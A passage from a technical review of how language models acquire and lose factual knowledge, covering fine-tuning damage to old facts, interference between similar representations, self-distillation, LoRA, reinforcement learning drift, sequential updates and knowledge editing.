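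*How do language models learn facts?* tested successive updates by replacing the people in the training data at regular intervals. The model's old knowledge degraded as before, but it learned each new group more easily as training went on. Chang and colleagues found no such improvement in OLMo between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The two results are compatible if most of the improvement comes early, while the model is still developing the mechanism it uses to recall facts, but neither experiment tests this.

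### From invented facts to the web

Researchers use invented facts because they can count the exposures exactly and rule out earlier knowledge. But such facts are unusually isolated. Nothing else in the training text mentions Zorgon, while a real politician appears in stories about parties, elections and colleagues, which may support or contradict the fact being learned. Chang and colleagues expect the learnability threshold to vary with the number of related facts and with conflicts between older and newer text. They also measured only probabilities, not the answers the model wrote, so their threshold marks where gains in probability vanish and doesn't show when the model starts to answer correctly.

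A harder test of the capacity estimates is WikiExpert, an 8-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues trained on restated versions of 6 million Wikipedia articles. Training made four passes over a trillion tokens of this text and a trillion tokens of general text. The model's score on SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it should have had room for all of Wikipedia, but it still missed more than three-quarters of the questions. Some of the answers are not in Wikipedia, and many facts may have had too few exposures, but a calculation based on tidy biographies clearly overstates what a model of this size will learn from real articles.

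The broader pattern seems to hold in large models. Li found that across 93 open models, accuracy on questions about facts ranging from well-known to obscure rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older and less widely reported events, the models often could neither give the figure nor recognise it. With more coverage they began to recognise it, and with still more they could produce it. They could not reliably produce the lottery numbers for any year. Only the developers could know how often each figure appeared in the training data, so the study supports the finding that recognition comes before recall but cannot show how many exposures each takes.

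## Why fine-tuning on new facts damages old ones

A developer can add facts to a model by fine-tuning it on a few thousand questions and answers until it gets nearly all of them right. But the model also starts to give wrong answers to other questions, including some that it answered correctly before.

Several researchers had suspected this before Gekhman and colleagues tested it with their SLiCK labels. Gekhman's team fixed the size of the training set, varied the share of Unknown facts in it, and fine-tuned PaLM 2-S for up to 50 passes. The test questions shared no facts with the training set, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

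The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training facts were Unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Leaving out the Unknown examples made almost no difference to the peak. After 50 passes it made a large one, which grew with the share of Unknown facts. The examples therefore did little harm until the model learned them. A straight-line formula fits the results well:

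$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For the half-and-half mixture, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned both sets in full. Both figures are about 2.4 points below the measured values, but the 4.2-point drop between them almost exactly matches the measured drop.

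The four-point drop is an average over facts of all kinds, including many the model never knew, so it understates the damage to facts the model knew well. When the model was fine-tuned only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes.

The damage also reached types of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where certain places are could make the model worse at answering who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

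Gekhman and colleagues suggest three precautions, none of which teaches the model the new facts. A developer can stop training early, although different tasks may peak at different times. Leaving out the Unknown examples also works, and they report that Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to match what the model already knew. The third option is to replace the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". In their test, this kept accuracy at 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer, however long it was trained. But at its peak the model answered only 58.7% of all questions, so it got about 36% of them right, compared with 43% without the replacement.

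### Separating the facts from the task

Training on questions and answers teaches a model a task as well as facts, and either could cause the damage. Kaplan and colleagues separated the two by scoring three sets of facts throughout training:

- 8,000 HighlyKnown facts in the training set. The model already has these facts, so its score on them shows how well it has learned the task;
- 8,000 Unknown facts in the training set, which show how many new facts it has learned;
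- other HighlyKnown facts, held out of training, which show how much old knowledge it can still produce.

In the main run, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out facts fell about 15 points from its early peak and stopped falling once the model had learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable in a control run without these Unknown facts, so the loss came from learning them rather than from learning to answer questions.

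The researchers then repeated the training while freezing parts of the model, which means leaving those weights unchanged.

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in training | not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

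Training only the attention layers protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, they got results in between. With one part trained, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% of the held-out ones. With another, it learned 8.6% and kept 91.8%. The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever weights they trained.

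Fine-tuning did more damage to facts the model knew less securely to begin with. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from around 16% to 4 or 5% in the control run, but hardly changed in the run with Unknown facts. Fine-tuning only on facts the model knows very well may therefore make its weakest knowledge even harder to reach.

### Three possible causes

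Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations, each with its own prediction:

- Copied behaviour. Training rewards the model for answering every question, including those whose answers it does not know, so it learns to guess. Any unknown facts should then do about the same harm, whatever they are about.
- Limited capacity. New facts take up room in the weights and push out old ones. The harm should grow with the number of facts and affect all kinds of old knowledge.
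- Interference. The model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing its answer about one also changes its answer about the other. The harm should be greatest for old facts that resemble the new ones.

To tell these apart, the researchers taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training method were the same in both cases, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

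The model learned all the new facts in every run. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers instead, it fell by at most 4 points, even at a million. Replacing the countries used as answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the harm came from the place names, not the answers.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

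| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference. The capacity explanation fits the result poorly, because the model also had to store the random identifiers in its weights. A million choices among about 200 countries take about 7.6 million bits to store, while by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, this model could store 3 billion bits.

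Copied behaviour is harder to rule out. Both kinds of name trained the model to answer questions it could not have known, so copied behaviour cannot be the main cause here. But a model may treat questions about names like "Loc_fcfb46ee" as obviously different and guess only on those. The experiment also used only one relation, between a place and its country, so it does not directly explain why Gekhman and colleagues found damage to unrelated kinds of question. In their formula for those questions, the penalty for learning Unknown facts was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Weaker overlap between unrelated subjects could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

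### The interference formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the list of $d$ numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up one term for every stored fact, and $s_y(x)$ is the score it gives to answer $y$ for subject $x$:

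$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, storing a fact about one subject would not affect the scores for other subjects. Real keys overlap, so each fact adds a little to those scores.

Now train this memory on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$:

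1. The model turns its scores into probabilities $p_y$. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is $-\log p_{a_j}$.
2. The loss changes with the score of each answer at the rate $p_y - \mathbb{1}[y = a_j]$. Training therefore raises the score of the right answer and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.
3. Applying this to $W$ gives the gradient $(\bar{u}_j - u_{a_j})\,k_{x_j}^\top$, where $\bar{u}_j = \sum_y p_y u_y$ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities.
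4. One training step of size $\eta$ goes against the gradient, so it adds $\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$ to the memory.
5. For an old subject $x_h$, this changes the score of answer $y$ by:

$$u_y^\top \Delta W_j\,k_{x_h} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh} \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The change in the old answer depends on the old subject only through $\rho_{jh}$, the overlap between the old subject's key and the new subject's key. If the overlap is zero, the old answer does not change.

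A small example with invented numbers shows how one new fact can change an old answer. Suppose the memory stores only one fact, that Milan is in Italy. All the vectors have length 1, and the output vectors for Italy and Greece are at right angles. We set $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than in real training, so that a single step is enough to show the effect. Milan starts with a score of 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. We then train the memory on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece or, in a separate run, that Loc_fcfb46ee is.

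| | Bergadena | Loc_fcfb46ee |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with Milan | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scores of the new place before the step | Italy 0.80, Greece 0 | Italy 0.10, Greece 0 |
| Scores of the new place after the step | Italy 0.11, Greece 0.69 | Italy −0.42, Greece 0.52 |
| Scores of Milan after the step | Italy 0.45, Greece 0.55 | Italy 0.95, Greece 0.05 |
| Answer for Milan | Greece | Italy |

In the Bergadena run, the starting scores give Italy a probability of 69%, so the step lowers Bergadena's score for Italy by 0.69 and raises its score for Greece by the same amount. Milan's scores change 0.8 times as much, about 0.55 each, which is just enough to put Greece ahead of Italy. In the random identifier run, the model also places the identifier in Greece, but Milan's scores change only a tenth as much as the identifier's.

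Over $M$ new facts, the effects on an old fact partly cancel out, and what remains acts like random noise. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as:

$$P_{\text{forget}} \approx g(m_h / \sigma_h) \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \frac{\eta^2 S_h}{d} \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2$$

The function $g$ falls as its input rises, $\sigma_h$ reflects the size of the noise, and $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer led the runner-up before training. Secure facts have large margins, which is consistent with the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts. Because $S_h$ is a sum of squared overlaps, cutting every overlap to a tenth lowers it as much as learning only a hundredth as many facts.

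The formula predicts which cases will be worse but not by how much. It fails when the similarities in the earlier table are used in it directly. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give $S_h$ a value of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places could not take it above 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The similarities evidently include something that all the names share and that does not cause interference. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the researchers found that representations of held-out subjects moved during training. The account is best read as qualitative, which is how Kaplan and colleagues describe it.

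### Keeping old answers while learning new ones

If the harm reaches old facts through the answer scores, it should help to limit how far the model's output probabilities move. Self-distillation does this by training the model to stay close to an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the task, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the original on known and Unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher:

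$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. With this method, the model ended at 90.8% on the held-out facts instead of 78.0%, but learned slightly fewer of the new facts (93.4% instead of 94.6%).

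The penalty applies only to the training questions, but it also protects facts outside the training set. The training questions' keys overlap with those of the old questions, so keeping probabilities steady on the training questions also steadies the old answers. The penalty mattered most for plausible rival answers. It worked about as well as the full version when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but had no effect when it covered 76 random tokens.

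A stronger penalty protects more old facts but slows the learning of new ones. The developer must also run a second model, the teacher, during training and find enough known facts to prepare it. A teacher copied before the model had learned the task gave worse results on both old and new facts.

Penalising changes to the weights themselves, an older idea, worked much less well. The table shows each method at its best setting.

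| Method | Held-out facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from the earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that seem most important | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | 83.4% | 94.8% |
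| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger setting of elastic weight consolidation kept 86.9% of the held-out facts, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. This may be because, in the formula, the size of the weight change $\Delta W_j$ depends on the new fact's key and answer but not on any old key. A penalty on that size is therefore the same for two updates of equal size, even if only one changes the model's answer about Milan.

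Freezing weights is the simpler choice if the model does not need to learn new facts, for example if the developer only wants to change the style of its answers. But the right weights to freeze depend on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training only the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, but training only a single group of them did.

Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers that mention facts only in passing. After 15,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest level of any run. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judging model rated answers better than the reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. Repeated scores for the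 same model before fine-tuning varied by up to 2 points, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning is within that variation.

### How many examples, and how much change

These experiments trained the model on the same facts many times. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found damage after a single pass. They sorted training facts into five groups by how often the original model completed them correctly, then fine-tuned five Llama models on sets ranging from 60 examples to a whole group.

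All the models did best with only 240 examples. When trained on facts it had never completed correctly, Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240. Its score also depended on how well it already knew the facts. After 1,920 examples, it scored 45.5% when trained on facts it had never got right, 53.9% when trained on the facts it knew best, and 57.5% when trained on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that MaybeKnown examples are the most useful.

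These results cast some doubt on the idea that fine-tuning does harm only as the model learns the new facts. After one pass through the training data, the model had probably learned few of them, yet its answers to well-known questions were already worse. Some of that loss may come from learning to guess, so copied behaviour could still explain part of the harm.

Ye and colleagues also tried to undo the damage by returning the weights that fine-tuning had changed most to their original values. In the model trained on 1,920 never-known facts, restoring the most changed 20% of the weights raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. Those weights accounted for over 90% of the total change, which is what Ye and colleagues mean by calling up to 90% of the updates unnecessary.

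Restoring too many weights does harm. Restoring 40% helped the model trained on never-known facts a little more but cut another model's accuracy to 6.9%, and restoring 60% ruined all the models.

Penalising weight changes failed in a test where Kaplan and colleagues required the model to keep almost all of its new facts. Ye and colleagues, who restored weights after training, mainly scored questions outside the training set, so their results don't show whether restoration would fail for the same reason. Accuracy on the training examples also improved after restoration, but this is weak evidence about new facts if the model had learned few of them. Restoration looks useful for cleaning up after fine-tuning on a task, but it is unproven as a way to keep new facts without harming old ones.

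### Adding facts with LoRA

Many developers use LoRA because it needs much less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. Even this small addition changes the output for almost every input that passes through the matrix, including inputs that involve old facts.

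In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev and colleagues (2025) used a rank-1 LoRA adapter to teach Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 new facts, then tested it on 21,036 questions. The model learned all the new facts when there were 500 and 98% of them when there were 3,000. But after a run with ten new facts, 409 of the 2,732 facts that had been HighlyKnown became Unknown. After a run with 100 new facts, 314 did, so the harm did not simply grow with the amount of new knowledge.

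The ten-fact model mostly repeated a few answers. It gave about half as many different answers as the original model, and it answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. The researchers had trained it for ten passes at a high learning rate, which probably made the repetition worse because the training set was so small.

The model also declined to answer much less often. The original model declined 3,189 times, or in about 15% of cases. After learning one new fact, it declined 758 times, and after learning ten, it never declined. Some of its apparent new knowledge came from this change alone, since it now answered questions it had previously declined despite knowing the answers.

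Pletenev and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the harm. Adding HighlyKnown facts to the training set generally gave the best balance of facts gained and lost, but with ten for every new fact, the model learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts. Paraphrasing the new questions made learning faster and did less harm on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding either ten paraphrases or ten known facts for each new fact significantly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

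In the runs with 500 new facts, about 80% of the lost facts shared a broad category, such as populated places, with a fact in the training set. This is only weak evidence for the interference account, because 500 facts would cover many of the 92 categories anyway.

### Reinforcement learning and output drift

Reinforcement learning, the other main method of post-training, seems to do much less damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on each task while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Fine-tuning on supplied answers could match the improvement only with larger drops on the unrelated tests.

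They attribute this to output drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and makes the successful ones more probable, so it favours solutions the model was already likely to produce. Training on supplied answers can move the model towards any solution.

Suppose any even number is a correct answer, and a model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling gives 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "8". The KL divergence from the old probabilities is then $\log 2$, or 0.69, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. A model trained to always answer "8" is also always right, but its KL divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions,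 reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the correct solution with the lowest KL divergence from the original model.

To test whether drift predicts forgetting, researchers trained a small image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58%. In the language models, drift explained 71%. The classifier forgot least when the researchers fine-tuned it on labels chosen to minimise drift, so reinforcement learning reduces forgetting only because it tends to find solutions with little drift.

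*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions with answers from a larger model, it gained 11.1 points on that test and lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. But the link between drift and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and they attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current answers.

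In one test, they removed the explicit penalty on drift that reinforcement learning often includes, and forgetting stayed low in nearly every case. This shows that the penalty is not what protects the model, but it does not refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who also trained without such a penalty and argue that drift stays low anyway.

The evidence from factual questions is mixed too. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy fell as drift rose, but they measured drift on well-known test questions, where it would be expected to accompany wrong answers. The success of self-distillation shows that limiting drift on the training questions can protect old facts. With the invented place names, however, the model learned both kinds of name perfectly but forgot far more with one of them, which suggests that the amount of drift cannot be the whole explanation. Drift is probably a useful warning sign when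 comparing training runs on the same data, but a poor guide to how much different sets of new facts will damage old ones.

Chen and colleagues found a practical compromise between the two methods. At the start of each training pass, they had the model write new answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those. The model forgot little or nothing and matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the task. Using answers the model wrote only once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting.

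Reinforcement learning is still not a good way to add facts. A model almost never produces an Unknown fact by itself, so a method that rewards the model's own correct answers would rarely find one to reward. In these experiments, the models mostly learned skills or learned to use what they already knew better.

### Larger models and other settings

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues used one model. Kaplan and colleagues used three, all with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the three generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. The two larger ones, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points on held-out facts, somewhat less than the smallest, which might suggest that the problem shrinks with size.

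Results from the largest models in these studies give little reason to think that size prevents this damage. After training on 1,920 facts it had never known, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 72.1% of the questions it had known best, compared with 89.8% after training on well-known facts. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 83.5% and 93.2%. The two models had different sets of best-known questions, so the comparison between them is rough, but the damage clearly affected the larger model too.

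Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the link between drift and forgetting holds for the largest models, or why drift on a new task disturbs old knowledge. All of these experiments measure the effects of one round of training, but a model in use may need many successive updates.

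## Changing, replacing and removing facts one after another

A model in use may need one correction this week and another the next, and each training run starts from weights that earlier runs have changed. A method that teaches one fact well may therefore fail when used to teach several in a row. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one at a time, and then asked it about the earlier ones. Their invented facts include a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it cools below −10 °C.

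The researchers compared two kinds of training text. Repeated statements used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied examples consisted of 24 different texts about each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with what people normally believe. For each fact, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next.

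The test questions were new to the model. Some asked for the fact itself, while others required the model to apply it or combine it with other knowledge, such as working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 46% of the questions about the first nineteen if it had learned every fact from varied examples, but 1% if it had learned them from repeated statements. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 36.8% and 2.9%.

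### Why the later training matters more

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples make each fact more durable. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the kind of text separately for the original fact and for the ten that followed. They repeated this with 24 original facts. The table shows how many questions about the original fact the model still answered correctly at the end.

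| | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while using them for the original fact made no clear difference. Varied examples in an earlier update therefore give little protection against a later update that lacks them.

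Training on repeated statements seems to teach the model to answer almost anything with the latest sentence. In 54 cases, a model trained this way failed every question about an earlier fact, and 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. Pletenev and colleagues' model had a similar problem and answered "Alençon" thousands of times.

Training for 24 steps on one sentence also changes the weights more in total than training for 24 steps on different examples. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference, so some of the advantage of varied examples may come from smaller updates.

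Training on the model's own answers reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it helped only partly in O'Neill and colleagues'. O'Neill and colleagues used distillation, in which a teacher copy of the model is given the new fact in its prompt and a student copy is trained to respond the same way without it. When the teacher wrote the practice answers in advance, the student scored 13% on the earlier facts at the end. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied target probabilities for each token, the student scored 27% with a penalty of KL(teacher‖student) and 31% with KL(student‖teacher). Direct training on good examples still worked best, reaching 46% with the same varied prompts.

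The researchers also tried to keep successive updates apart. A method called O-LoRA adds a penalty when a new LoRA addition responds to the same input directions as earlier ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i<k} \left\| A_i A_k^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Here $A_i$ is the LoRA matrix $A$ from fact $i$, and the double bars measure the size of the product, which is zero if the two matrices respond to entirely separate directions. The penalty cut the average overlap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The overlap was already small, so there was little for the penalty to remove. Updates can also interfere in ways that this measure does not capture.

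### What remains when the answers fail

O'Neill and colleagues then checked whether later training had erased the forgotten facts. For each one, they tracked the log probability $\ell$ of a sentence stating it:

$$s_i(t) = \frac{\ell(f_i;\theta_t) - \ell(f_i;\theta_0)}{\ell(f_i;\theta_i) - \ell(f_i;\theta_0)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the sentence for fact $i$, $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_i$ for the weights just after the model learned that fact, and $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ facts. The value is 1 immediately after the model learns the fact and 0 if the sentence is no more probable than it was originally.

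In the 54 cases where the model failed every question, it kept a median of 69% of the log probability that the fact's sentence had gained when the model learned it. If that gain had been 10, making the sentence about 22,000 times as probable, keeping 69% of it would leave the sentence about 1,000 times as probable as before the model learned the fact. The model can still fail to answer, because a newer sentence may be more probable.

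This is indirect evidence that the facts were still in the weights. The researchers measured one sentence per fact and did not show that the answers were still available.

The updates also made the model worse at general questions. After it was taught twenty facts through varied examples, its score on 100 general questions, mostly mathematics and exam questions, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, which would be a very large loss for twenty facts. The model had not simply lost the ability to reason about such facts, because when the researchers put the relevant fact back in the prompt, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required using it.

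### Recognising a fact and producing it

A fact can also survive in a form that lets the model recognise an answer it no longer produces. As described earlier, Davidson and colleagues found that their models learned to verify facts before they could generate them, and that verification held up better when training moved on to other facts. They call the difference the generation-verification gap and define it with two scores:

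$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y^* \mid x, r)\right]$$

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P(\text{no} \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right]$$

The subject is $x$, the relation is $r$, the right answer is $y^*$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a plausible wrong one. $U_G$ is the average chance that the model produces the right answer. $U_V$ is the average chance that it judges a proposed answer correctly when a share $\alpha$ of the proposals are wrong. Because a model could score well by always giving the more common verdict, the researchers also subtract what that would earn:

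$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

The correction can change whether a model looks useful as a checker. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, $U_V$ is 0.84 and $U_V'$ is 0.34, so the model is a useful checker. If only a tenth are wrong, $U_V$ is 0.81, and a user would do better to accept every proposal.

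Davidson and colleagues trained their models only on plain statements of the facts, not on the test questions. Once a model had learned a fact, they replaced the answer in all ten training sentences and continued training on only the new version. The model soon produced the new answer and almost never the old one. But when they asked it whether each answer was correct, it accepted both. They call this a "multi-verse" state.

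The training text never included a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real updates seldom include one either. When a company announces a new chief executive, it mentions the new name far more often than it states that the predecessor no longer holds the job. A model trained on such text might name the right person and still agree with a user who suggests the predecessor.

### The gap in deployed models

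Davidson and colleagues measured the same gap in deployed models, using the share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers mentioned earlier. For each event, they asked the model for the figure, then had it judge the correct figure and an altered one. The altered share prices were within 2% of the real ones, so a rough memory of the price would not have been enough to tell them apart.

This table gives averages over the three topics. Half of the proposed answers are wrong, and the models are set to a low level of thinking (the intermediate text they generate before answering).

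| Model | Produces the right answer ($U_G$) | Judges answers correctly ($U_V$) | Uncorrected gap | Judging above chance ($U_V'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

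A wider uncorrected gap does not mean that a model recognises more. The gap is widest in the smallest models, and GPT 5.4 nano, which has the widest, judges answers less accurately than chance. GPT 5.4's score for producing answers stayed at 0.45 when its thinking was raised to a medium level, although it accepted more of the correct figures and slightly more of the wrong ones.

Davidson and colleagues looked for traces of replaced facts using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a given song held a given position in a given week. When the song was wrong but had held that position in a nearby week, the odds that either model would reject it were roughly 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest when the song had held the position just one week away.

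This resembles the multi-verse state, but it may have a simpler cause. Gemini 3 Flash confused songs from the following weeks about as often as songs from the preceding weeks, which looks more like uncertainty about dates than a failure to discard old answers. The experiment with invented facts is better evidence because the researchers controlled which facts replaced which.

### Editing one fact directly

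Instead of training on new text, a developer can try to calculate the weight change that a single fact requires. Researchers call this knowledge editing. The best-known approach, locate-then-edit, uses the same kind of memory as Kaplan and colleagues' interference formula: a subject's key $k$ produces an output $v = Wk$, which favours a particular answer. Suppose someone wants the model to complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Microsoft". (Researchers often test editing with false facts like this one.)

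1. Locate. The researchers disturb the model's internal representation of "Windows Mobile 6.5", then restore the original values one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Microsoft", that layer probably contributes to the fact.
2. Compute. They search for an output $v^*$ that makes the model say "Apple", then calculate a weight change that produces it. The smallest such change is:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

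3. Apply. They add $\Delta W$ to the weights. The layer's output for this subject is now $Wk + (v^* - Wk) = v^*$.

An edit that changes the output for a subject's key $k$ from $Wk$ to $v^*$ changes the output for another subject, with key $k_h$, by $(v^* - Wk)$ times $k^\top k_h / k^\top k$. Like fine-tuning, an edit can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys.

The editing method ROME makes a narrow change to the weights at a location found by tracing, while its successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers (Wen and Zhang, 2025, *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*). A more recent method, AlphaEdit, only changes the weights in directions that should leave the model's existing knowledge intact.

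Researchers usually judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, answers unrelated questions as it did before, and can use the new fact to answer questions that depend on it.

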